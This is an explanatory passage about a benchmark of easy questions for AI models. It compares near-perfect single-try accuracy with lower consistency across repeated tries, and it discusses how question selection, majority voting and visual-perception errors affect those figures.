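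The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required them to be consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this measure, at 92.4%.

Some drop is unavoidable, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The figures also overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries.

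How much voting helps on a long task depends on how the model's errors are distributed. If the model had a 3% chance of error on every question, repeating each question until one answer led by three votes would reduce its errors to about one in 34,000 questions. Voting would not help if the model always missed the same 3% of questions. The exam's errors are far from evenly spread, since 73% of them involve visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than on text.

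The same five models scored 100% when only one of several attempts had to succeed, so they can produce the right answers. A sound checker could pick out those answers, but to check the number of mugs without steam, it would first have to recognise mugs and steam in the photograph, which the models sometimes fail to do.
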